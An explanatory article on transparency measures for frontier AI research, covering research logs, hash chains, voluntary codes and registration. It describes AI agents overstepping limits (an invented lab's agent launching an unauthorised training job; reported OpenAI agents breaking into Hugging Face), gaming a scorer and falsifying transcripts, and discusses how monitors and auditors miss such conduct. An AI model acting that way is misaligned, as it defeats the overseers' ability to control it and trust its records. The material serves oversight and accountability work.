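# Transparency measures for strong AI research: research logs, voluntary codes, project reports and mandatory registration

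## What the measures are and what problem they address

Transparency measures for strong AI research are rules and practices through which the people building the most advanced AI systems let outsiders know what they are building. The measures range in strictness from a dated record that a laboratory keeps for itself to legally required registration on an official list. The proposals date back to the early 2010s, when such systems were hypothetical.

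### Strong AI, frontier models and training runs

Strong AI, which many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. The terminology has never been settled. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists a dozen names for advanced AI, including "human-level AI" and "superintelligence", and they do not all mean the same thing. The early proposals were about strong AI. Recent laws mostly target frontier models, which are nearer and easier to measure. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains such a model or has begun to.

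*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of a model into design, training, enhancement and deployment. In design, engineers choose the structure of the neural network and the data. In training, the network processes that data, and its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, change step by step. This stage takes the most computing power ("compute"), often thousands of specialised chips in one data centre, and engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Enhancement covers later adjustments such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. For disclosure purposes, a training run is the whole computation that produces the weights, including later reinforcement learning. Several US state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Compute suits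 this purpose because a large cluster of chips takes up a building and draws a great deal of electricity, so it is easier to track than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy.

Deploying a model means putting it to use, whether or not it is released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and may give it permissions that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged work inside the company, especially AI research, even if the public can also use it. Under the first, narrower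 definition, a model stops counting as internally deployed on the day it is released, even though it may still be writing the code for its successor.

Research logs, voluntary codes, project reports and mandatory registration concern what a developer is building, who is doing the work, and how. "Transparency" in AI can also refer to interpretability, which is research that tries to explain why a finished model produces the outputs it does. A company could publish the purpose, size and staffing of all its projects without being able to explain its model's outputs, or fully understand its model without disclosing that it exists.

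### What developers know before anyone else

Most people outside an AI company learn about a project when the company announces a product, rather than when it plans the training run. OpenAI, for example, reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, according to the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

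The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said the model had been "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Three days after the announcement, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve hastily convened finance leaders to discuss the danger to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. Later that month, the main US civilian cyber agency still had no access to the model.

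The UK's AI Security Institute published its own tests of the model within six days of the announcement (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*), so it probably had the model before the public had heard of it. Germany's cyber agency had been in contact with Anthropic some weeks before the announcement but had not been able to test anything, and other European bodies reported only fragmentary access, according to *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of reporting by Politico. Anthropic also said it had been in discussions with US officials. Some governments therefore hear about new models before the press release, but the developer has largely decided which governments hear early and how much they hear.

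The US government became more active in the summer, though not in an orderly way. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that were already available to customers. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the order followed a warning to the White House from Amazon's chief executive. Two weeks later, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the government was letting some American firms have Mythos. *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* (Bhutia) mentions a new order from President Trump on screening models before release. Such screening addresses only the last part of the problem, because by the time a model is ready for release,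 training is over and the company's staff may have worked with it for months.

Kwon and Casper explain why AI models are hard to monitor before release. Outsiders can learn about a product on the market even if its maker doesn't cooperate, because users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. None of this happens with a model that only employees use. Regulators in some other dangerous fields collect information before a product reaches the market. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing starts. For AI, Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight depends on information that only oversight could force companies to disclose.

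The gap may widen if companies keep their most capable models internal. Of the 20 researchers in the interview study who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to do this with models capable of AI research, and only a fifth expected public deployment. These are predictions from a small sample, and participants also named the need for revenue, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting about capabilities as pressures against secrecy. Still, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly argues that companies may have strong incentives to keep their most advanced future systems internal for as long as they use them. If so, a rule that begins to apply at release would never apply to those systems.

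Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders should care about models they cannot use, because a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research could manipulate safety results, slip exploitable flaws into code, or poison the training data of later models. They also concede that disclosure has drawbacks. News of a training run well before release is valuable to competitors, and a visible shift of compute towards internal research could push rivals to speed up their own. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive detail to regulators or trusted third parties in private, which some advocates of full publicity would reject.

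### The instruments, from log to register

Four instruments recur in the proposals. The order below runs from the least compulsion to the most.

A research log is a dated record of experiments, training runs and the actions of AI agents used in research. A laboratory makes it as the work is done and can keep it private. A voluntary code is a published set of commitments that a developer may choose to sign. It relies on reputation and on whatever the signatories agree to do about violations. In a project report, a developer tells a state authority about AI development that it has planned or under way. Registration puts a developer or a model on an official list, as New York's RAISE Act does for large developers. It gives notice but does not by itself require the developer to get permission. These measures do not include licensing, which does require permission.

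The usual proposal for handling reports and registrations is an oversight unit, a government body that receives them, checks them and can act on them. Without one, mandatory reports would have no designated recipient.

Two proposals with the same name can differ enormously, so it helps to put five questions to each:

1. Who has to disclose? The answer might be every AI researcher, or a handful of companies above a threshold.
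2. What do they disclose? A developer's name and address tell an official much less than the planned size of a run and the uses of the model inside the company.
3. When? Notice before a training run leaves time to object to it. Notice at release does not.
4. To whom? The recipient can be the public, an oversight unit bound to secrecy, or an auditor.
5. What follows if the disclosure is false or never comes? For many proposals the honest answer is "nothing in particular".

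### One laboratory under each measure

Tarn, an invented laboratory, plans a model in January. On 1 March it starts a training run that will take 150 days at a steady pace and use 3 × 10^26 operations. From August its engineers use the model to write code and design experiments for the next one. In October an agent built on the model launches an unauthorised training job, and an engineer shuts it down. Tarn releases the model the following February. Without transparency measures, most officials first hear of the project then, thirteen months after the plan and six months after internal use began.

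The table gives one plausible version of each instrument. Real ones vary.

| Measure | Who | What | When | To whom | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research log | Tarn's staff, under company policy | Every experiment, training job and agent action | As the work happens | Nobody outside, unless an investigator asks | Internal discipline |
| Voluntary code | Tarn, if it signed | A summary of its tests and safeguards | At release, in February | The public | Criticism, perhaps expulsion from the code |
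| Project report | Any developer planning a run above 10^26 operations | Purpose, planned compute, start date, safeguards | Before the run, in January | The oversight unit, in confidence | A fine, if the statute provides one |
| Registration | Any developer whose run has passed 10^26 operations | Names of the developer and the model | About 20 April | An official list | A fine, if the statute provides one |

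The April date follows from the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, which the run reaches on its fiftieth day, a third of the way through. If the law had used a threshold of measured ability instead, Tarn would have had nothing to register until there was a model good enough to test, probably in the summer. The choice of threshold therefore decides much of what registration can achieve.

The October incident shows a different weakness. Tarn's January report and April registration were accurate, but only the log mentions the unauthorised training job, because nobody had planned it. The least compulsory measure therefore holds the most detailed evidence, and an oversight unit with a right to inspect logs would be in a much better position than one that only files reports.

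Suppose Tarn wants to keep the project secret. It can decline to sign the code without breaking any promise. Under a reporting or registration law, its silence would be an offence, but the unit would have to learn of the project from an employee, a chip supplier or an electricity bill before it could act.

### Where the proposals came from

The first proposals were closer to requiring researchers to get permission than to requiring them to give notice. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), an expansion of a 2011 conference paper, Yampolskiy and Fox argued that research into AGI without careful safety design in advance is unethical. They wanted AI research review boards comparable to those that review medical research. A team of experts would decide whether each proposal concerned narrow AI, meaning software for one specific domain, or might lead to AGI. Work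 that might lead to AGI would face measures ranging from supervision through funding limits to a complete ban, while safety research would be encouraged.

They cited two precedents as evidence that this could work. Institutional review boards have overseen university research in medicine and the social sciences since the 1970s and have shaped practice despite weak formal powers. Biologists have largely kept to the limits on recombinant DNA experiments that the Asilomar conference set in the 1970s. Both precedents concern scientists who mostly worked in universities and published their results, so they are weaker evidence of how companies guarding a commercial lead would behave.

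Yampolskiy and Fox did not specify who would set up the boards, who would have to submit proposals, or what would happen to a laboratory that submitted none. Sorting proposals was also harder than it looked. Their examples of harmless narrow AI were mail sorting and spellchecking, and a late-2010s proposal to train a network to predict the next word of a text would arguably have been classified the same way.

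Wilson (2013), in *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies*, proposed an international regime covering AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology, which would at least have dealt with research moving abroad. The risk analysis *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) described other difficulties with review boards. They might misjudge which projects are risky, lack authority over foreign projects if they are national bodies, or overlook projects run in secret. A later and more institutional version of the review board, in Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), was modeled on the biosafety committee, with added features from the committees that review human-subject and animal research.

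A second group of proposals aimed less to stop research than to let people see it. In 2016 Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, in *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, asked for openness about "what AI is used for and how it works". Ben Goertzel worked on open-source AGI, Bill Hibbard was a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and their co-author David Hanson ran a robotics company. They argued that knowing how a system works would let computer scientists everywhere look for its flaws, as programmers do with the Linux operating system, and that knowing what it is used for would let people recognise and resist hidden persuasion and press for treaties on military uses. They also feared that groups falling behind in a race would expose the public to risk, and thought that an informed public could act to prevent it. They made their demand through an online petition,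 which asked for disclosure to humanity in general but did not specify who had to disclose, by when, or any penalty for failing to do so.

A few months later, Hibbard (2017) made the demand more specific in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*. A conference at Asilomar, the site of the earlier DNA meeting, had produced 23 principles for AI development. Two mentioned transparency, one about finding out why an AI system caused harm and the other about explaining judicial decisions made by AI. Hibbard called these "much too narrow". Both concern explaining a system already in use, whereas he wanted the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems made known to everyone. He refused to sign the principles, arguing that without this disclosure the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret vague principles fairly.

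Unlike the petition, Hibbard's reply addressed cheating. He argued that even respectable firms hide things, citing the software Volkswagen used to conceal its cars' emissions. He therefore wanted governments to look for undeclared AI projects as they look for weapons programmes. Two signs would help them, heavy use of processors, bandwidth and electricity, and a learning system's need to interact with the world. The first has held up well and resembles the case Sastry and colleagues later made for compute. The second looks weaker now, since a model that works only on its owner's code may have little contact with the world that an outsider could observe. Hibbard also answered the objection that openness would help malicious builders. He replied that data mattered more than algorithms, so publishing methods would help them little. He did not say what counts as "advanced", when in a project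 the duty would begin, or what a government should do with a developer it had caught.

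## Keeping research logs

A research log is the easiest transparency measure to adopt. Many laboratories already have the raw material because the software that runs AI agents usually saves a transcript of each session. These transcripts only help an investigator who knows what they cover and whether anybody has altered them, and there may be far too many to read.

### What a log contains

A good log entry lets a colleague who was not there work out what the researchers wanted to learn, what they ran and what happened. It records the purpose of the experiment, the code version, the data, the compute used, the result (even if it was a failure) and who approved the work.

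Log entries need to be longer for AI agents, which are systems built on a model that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that a reviewer can question a human engineer long after a code change, but can't question an agent once its session has ended. The log therefore has to include the agent's prompts, reasoning, tool calls and outputs as they occur.

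Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that results alone can mislead. An agent that fixes a bug may have understood it or may have copied the repair from the project's history, and only the steps it took show which. They want a log to cover the inputs (instructions, tools and settings), the execution (each step of reasoning and action) and the outputs, including how the grader reached its score. When they used log analysis on a test in which agents handle airline customers' requests, they found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had made the test understate by nearly 50% how reliably agents could succeed in all of five attempts.

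The table shows an entry from Tarn, the fictional laboratory whose agent launched an unauthorised training job in October. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.

| Field | Entry 3 of Tarn's log |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 October, 02:05 to 03:05 |
| Purpose | Find out whether a different learning rate speeds up training of the next model |
| Person responsible | Engineer R. M. |
| Code and data | Training script, version 7d41c0e; text collection B, version 12 |
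| Agent | Coding agent running Tarn's own model, version of 2 October |
| Prompt | Compare two learning rates on the small test model, using at most 100 chip-hours |
| Tool calls | Read earlier results; edited the training script; submitted a job for 900 chips |
| Output | Agent's report that the small test was inconclusive and that it had begun a larger one |
| Compute used | 900 chip-hours |
| Approval | Small test only, by the team lead, 13 October |
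| Result | R. M. stopped the job; no finding |
| Previous hash | 757 |
| Hash of this entry | 439 |

People write the purpose and the approval, and software can fill in nearly everything else. A reader who compares the rows can see that the agent used 900 chip-hours when the team lead had approved 100. The result alone would show only that an experiment on learning rates had produced nothing useful.

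Kainan and Hershman's proposed format would record most of this. It requires an accountable owner, start and end times, and a statement of how the work ended, but makes the names of human reviewers optional. It has no dedicated field for compute because its designers had ordinary software changes in mind. A laboratory would have to add one before an outsider could compare a training run's compute with a legal threshold.

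### Detecting altered entries

After an incident like Tarn's, someone may want to falsify the log, for example by changing 900 chip-hours to 90 to bring the job within its approved limit. Engineers can make such a change detectable with a hash chain, which is the purpose of the last two rows of the entry.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size. The same text always gives the same number, and with a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that gives it too. In a hash chain, the input for each new hash is the new entry together with the previous hash:

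h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

In a toy version small enough to check by hand, each entry is just its compute figure, h_0 is 1, and H is the remainder after dividing 31 × h_(i−1) + entry_i by 997. For entry 3, h_2 is 757 and the compute figure is 900, so 31 × 757 + 900 = 24,367, which leaves a remainder of 439 as h_3.

| Entry | Chip-hours | Original hash | Hash if entry 3 becomes 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
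| 1 | 120 | 151 | 151 |
| 2 | 64 | 757 | 757 |
| 3 | 900 | 439 | 626 |
| 4 | 48 | 696 | 511 |
| 5 | 200 | 839 | 89 |

Changing entry 3 alters its own hash and every later one. (With the toy function a forger could also adjust entry 4 to bring the later hashes back into line. SHA-256 makes that infeasible.)

A forger can recompute the whole chain from entry 3 onwards in moments with a computer, so the chain proves little while Tarn holds the only copy. If Tarn sends its latest hash to an outsider every evening, the outsider holds 839, while the forged log's last hash is 89, and the mismatch exposes the change. With a real hash function, the outsider learns practically nothing about the experiments from the number, so Tarn could deposit it with an oversight unit without revealing any secrets. Tarn could still rewrite anything logged since the last deposit, which is a reason to deposit often.

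No chain can reveal work that never entered the log. If Tarn's engineers had run the October job on a rented cluster and recorded nothing, the remaining hashes would still be valid. A chain also protects an entry that was false from the start as well as it protects a true one. Kainan and Hershman concede similar limits for the digital signatures in their scheme. A valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the record is complete or true, and it does not stop anyone from deleting the whole record.

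To find work missing from a log, an investigator needs a second set of records that the log's keeper does not control, and records of compute use are the obvious choice. For example, a cluster of 10,000 chips supplies 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the log accounts for 200,000 and the data centre's own records show 25,000 idle, somebody used the other 15,000 for work that was not logged. This check suits large training runs, but it would probably miss a small experiment, and it cannot help with a cluster the investigator doesn't know about.

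### Registering experiments in advance

Preregistration is another way to make missing work visible. Researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect any data, so the register lists an experiment even if its results are never published. Medicine has used preregistration the longest. The US register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries. Psychologists adopted it later, after a crisis of confidence in their field. In 2015 a large project repeated published psychology experiments, and only 36% of the repeats gave statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the originals.

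Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that AI research needs preregistration even more than other research does, because another trial takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers can easily keep trying until they like the answer. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. The versions differed in, for example, the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring and others showed the reverse, so a researcher could have supported almost any conclusion by choosing which versions to report.

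Researchers using Vaccaro's template would specify the exact model version, the prompts word for word, the sampling settings, the compute limits and the rules for discarding responses. They would also have to disclose how many prompts and models they had tried in pilot runs. They could still explore freely, as long as they labelled the results as exploratory.

Vaccaro writes about experiments on how agents behave, which are much smaller than training runs. The argument applies most naturally to safety tests, since a company that has registered a test in advance will find it harder to rerun it quietly until the model passes. The evidence that preregistration works is encouraging, but it comes from research on people, where registered studies have smaller effects and more null results. Researchers can also cheat easily by running the experiment first and registering it afterwards. A tamper-evident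 log would expose this if it included the first run, so preregistration and logging work better together than either does alone.

### What researchers and regulators ask for

Recent proposals focus on AI agents. In May 2026, scientists, developers and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety, and included auditability among ten principles for managing agents. An agent is auditable if authorised people can reconstruct and verify what it decided and did, while it runs and afterwards. Developers would record its inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including plans it rejected. The organisations using the agents would protect the logs against tampering, and where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software would keep their records consistent. The principle is not binding, and it applies to research agents as well as customer-service agents.

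Progress on a common format is uneven. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, finds that researchers still lack a standard way to analyse logs. Kirgis and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They note that open-source tools now support standard formats and that some prominent public leaderboards have begun to publish logs alongside scores. Kainan and Hershman offer the most detailed specification, but they do not report that it is in use, and their employer, JFrog, sells software for storing and releasing code. A common format would matter most to an oversight unit, which would otherwise need different software for each company's logs.

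Logs can contain trade secrets, personal data and sometimes passwords, so most proposals would restrict who sees them, although the AI 2040 plan includes a public log database. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) discuss access for internal auditors in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Auditors who can read logs and code give better assurance than auditors who only read policies, but each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. The paper's options for limiting access include letting only some auditors see the most sensitive material, having auditors inspect records in a controlled setting called a clean room, and limiting how long access lasts. Anthropic intends to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to systems and data comparable to what its own employees get, according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25%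 of its research and development*.

The law mostly addresses products. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records are meant to let providers and users spot emerging risks and monitor the system once it is on the market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, so Article 12 would not require Tarn to record the experiments behind its next model.

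### The Hugging Face incident

The best test so far of what research logs can establish came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many found a way to communicate, and some of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outsiders could work out from the records. METR is a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the unauthorised message board the agents had used, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

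They established from these that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also date the board's first message to the evening of 8 July, an agent's posting of working Hugging Face credentials to 10 July, and the break-in to 11 July. They had good evidence of motive too. Many agents had been struggling with exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed, and were looking for a general way to trick the automated scorer. In an AI-assisted classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. Hugging Face's own server records could have revealed the intrusion, but not the agents' reasoning.

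METR could also use the two sets of records to test how complete they were. It drew 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. It estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' working environments had reset, so the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of that activity.

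Gaps in the records left some questions open. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them and check its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Some agents had communicated through channels outside the dataset. METR never learned why so many agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July.

Tampering is a more worrying gap. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not exclude subtler ones. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. METR saw no case of an agent trying to deceive a human. Even so, grading agents on their logs is risky, because it gives them a reason to falsify those logs. Kainan and Hershman want software to store session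 logs beyond the agents' reach, which seems a minimum after July.

The message board had a similar weakness, because agents had gained administrator rights on a cluster running the software that hosted it by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board by then, but cannot rule it out. A hash of the board's contents, stored every night where the agents could not reach it, would have largely settled the question.

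Other gaps came from the terms of access. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from redactions noted in the report. METR and OpenAI agreed not to cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI also chose which records to supply. It first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR described the limits of that selection, OpenAI provided 1,196 from a simpler and broader search, and METR substantially revised its report. Without the second set, METR would have had a noticeably poorer picture, even though OpenAI was cooperating.

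METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. It stands by its conclusions, but admits it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. Six days was also a short time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

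### Who can read it all

METR's researchers could not have read the transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read one million tokens. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. METR instead had AI agents do most of the reading and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

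Routine review is harder still, because the logs never stop growing. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Suppose that a person spends one minute on each hour of an agent's work:

- 30,000 agents × 24 hours = 720,000 agent-hours a day
- 720,000 minutes of review ÷ 60 = 12,000 hours of reading a day
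- 12,000 hours ÷ 8 hours per reviewer = 1,500 reviewers

That assumes reviewers work seven days a week. With a five-day week, Anthropic would need 2,100 reviewers. A minute is also only enough to skim an hour of work by a system that writes much faster than people read.

Anthropic therefore has software do nearly all of the reviewing. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the company's figures. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a human. The agents work roughly five million hours a week, so people review about one case for every 100,000 agent-hours. Whether that is too few depends on how much the automated filters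 miss, which the figures do not show.

Random sampling can partly check the filters. If one transcript in a thousand contains a certain problem, a reviewer who reads 3,000 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example (1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95). Sampling is much worse at finding a single event. If only one transcript in a million records an unauthorised training job, a sample of 3,000 has about a 0.3% chance of including it. Dubois and colleagues recommend also choosing some transcripts deliberately, such as runs with error messages or suspiciously quick successes, and reading what happened just before and after the point of interest.

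They also caution against relying on automated scanners alone. Simple word searches fail easily. When they searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" to find agents that had refused a task, they missed refusals worded differently. Scanners built on language models do better, especially with explicit signs of cheating, but they are less reliable with subtle ones and work best when people check a sample of their verdicts. Automated code review is also useful but incomplete. Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

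METR had more trouble with its AI readers. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, which could make misconduct look more innocent than it was. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception by its readers but was not confident that it would have. Using a different developer's model would reduce this worry but would mean showing one company's logs to another company's system.

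Hiring more people might not solve the problem either. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors with full research transcripts did little better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones. Reviewers are much more likely to find problems when evidence from outside the log shows them where to look, such as a break-in at another company or 15,000 unexplained chip-hours.

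## Voluntary codes of conduct

A laboratory that keeps good research logs still decides who sees them. If it signs a voluntary code, it publicly commits to some of those decisions before it knows what it will have to disclose. It may comply to avoid embarrassment or to gain an advantage, such as easier dealings with a regulator.

### Policies, pledges and codes with legal credit

The term "voluntary code" is used for three different things. The first is a company policy, which one developer writes and can change at any time. The second is a joint pledge, in which several companies make the same promises, usually at a government's invitation. The third is a code attached to a law, which companies can follow to show that they comply with that law.

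| | Company policy | Joint pledge | Code with legal credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | White House commitments of 2023 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| Who drafts it | The company | Companies and a government | Independent experts |
| Who checks | The company, and anyone who reads what it publishes | Nobody in particular | A regulator |
| What a signatory gains | Trust among customers, staff and officials | Much the same, and perhaps a delay in regulation | A simpler way to show compliance |
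| If it stops complying | Criticism | Criticism | It must prove compliance another way or risk a fine |

### The EU code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice accompanies the EU AI Act, which requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them and, for the most advanced models, to manage their risks. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code is not legally binding and is a stopgap until European technical standards arrive in August 2027 or later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

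The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would have by proving compliance in other ways. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

The code has three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter applies to general-purpose models, except free and open-source ones that pose no systemic risk. Before a model goes on the EU market, signatories fill in a standard form covering its architecture, training method, data, compute and energy use, and they keep the form for at least ten years. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The table shows who receives what information under the transparency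 and safety chapters, based on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

| When | What the signatory provides | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Within five business days of adopting or updating it | Its full safety framework | AI Office |
| Before release | A report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards | AI Office |
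| After a serious incident | An incident report, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected | Regulators |
| On request | The documentation form | AI Office, and businesses that build on the model |
| When needed to reduce risks | Summaries of the framework and model report | The public |

The framework must include the company's forecast of when its models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far. This is the closest the code comes to giving officials advance notice of research. Signatories must also run lighter tests at set points during development, such as each time training compute reaches a certain level.

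If Tarn had signed, the AI Office would have had the company's framework before the model's release in February. But the model report could have arrived as late as that month, when Tarn's engineers had already been using the model for half a year. The office would probably never have learned of the unauthorised training job in October, because an engineer stopped it before it did any harm. The public would have found out little through the code, since it only encourages companies to publish their documentation.

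Some 26 companies signed the code at the start, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

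The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation is partly right, because the AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and order recalls. But a company that dislikes the code can still comply with the Act in its own way. The legal pressure is also the main reason to expect more of this code than of the American pledges, which no law backs.

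### From the 2023 pledges to the 2026 Accord

Seven companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple in July 2024. In the two commitments on disclosure, the companies agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another, and to publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. The rest covered adversarial testing, protection of model weights, rewards for people who report flaws, labelling of AI-generated content, research on social risks, and work on problems such as climate change.

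The July text applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so a company behind the leaders might never have built a model it covered. The September text applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Neither version made anyone responsible for checking.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, an international group of 16 companies, including Zhipu AI from China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, with thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where doing so would reveal sensitive commercial information or increase risk.

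Anthropic had similarly promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies more on published roadmaps for safety work and reports on risk. Outsiders may therefore learn more about Anthropic's risks but have less assurance that it will act on them. The change also shows how little a policy binds the company that wrote it, although Anthropic did make the change publicly.

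The latest pledge came after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it, including four "layers of controls and audits":

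1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump described it as morally binding, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It does not name an auditor or set a common method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Instead, the companies will meet regularly to work out standards.

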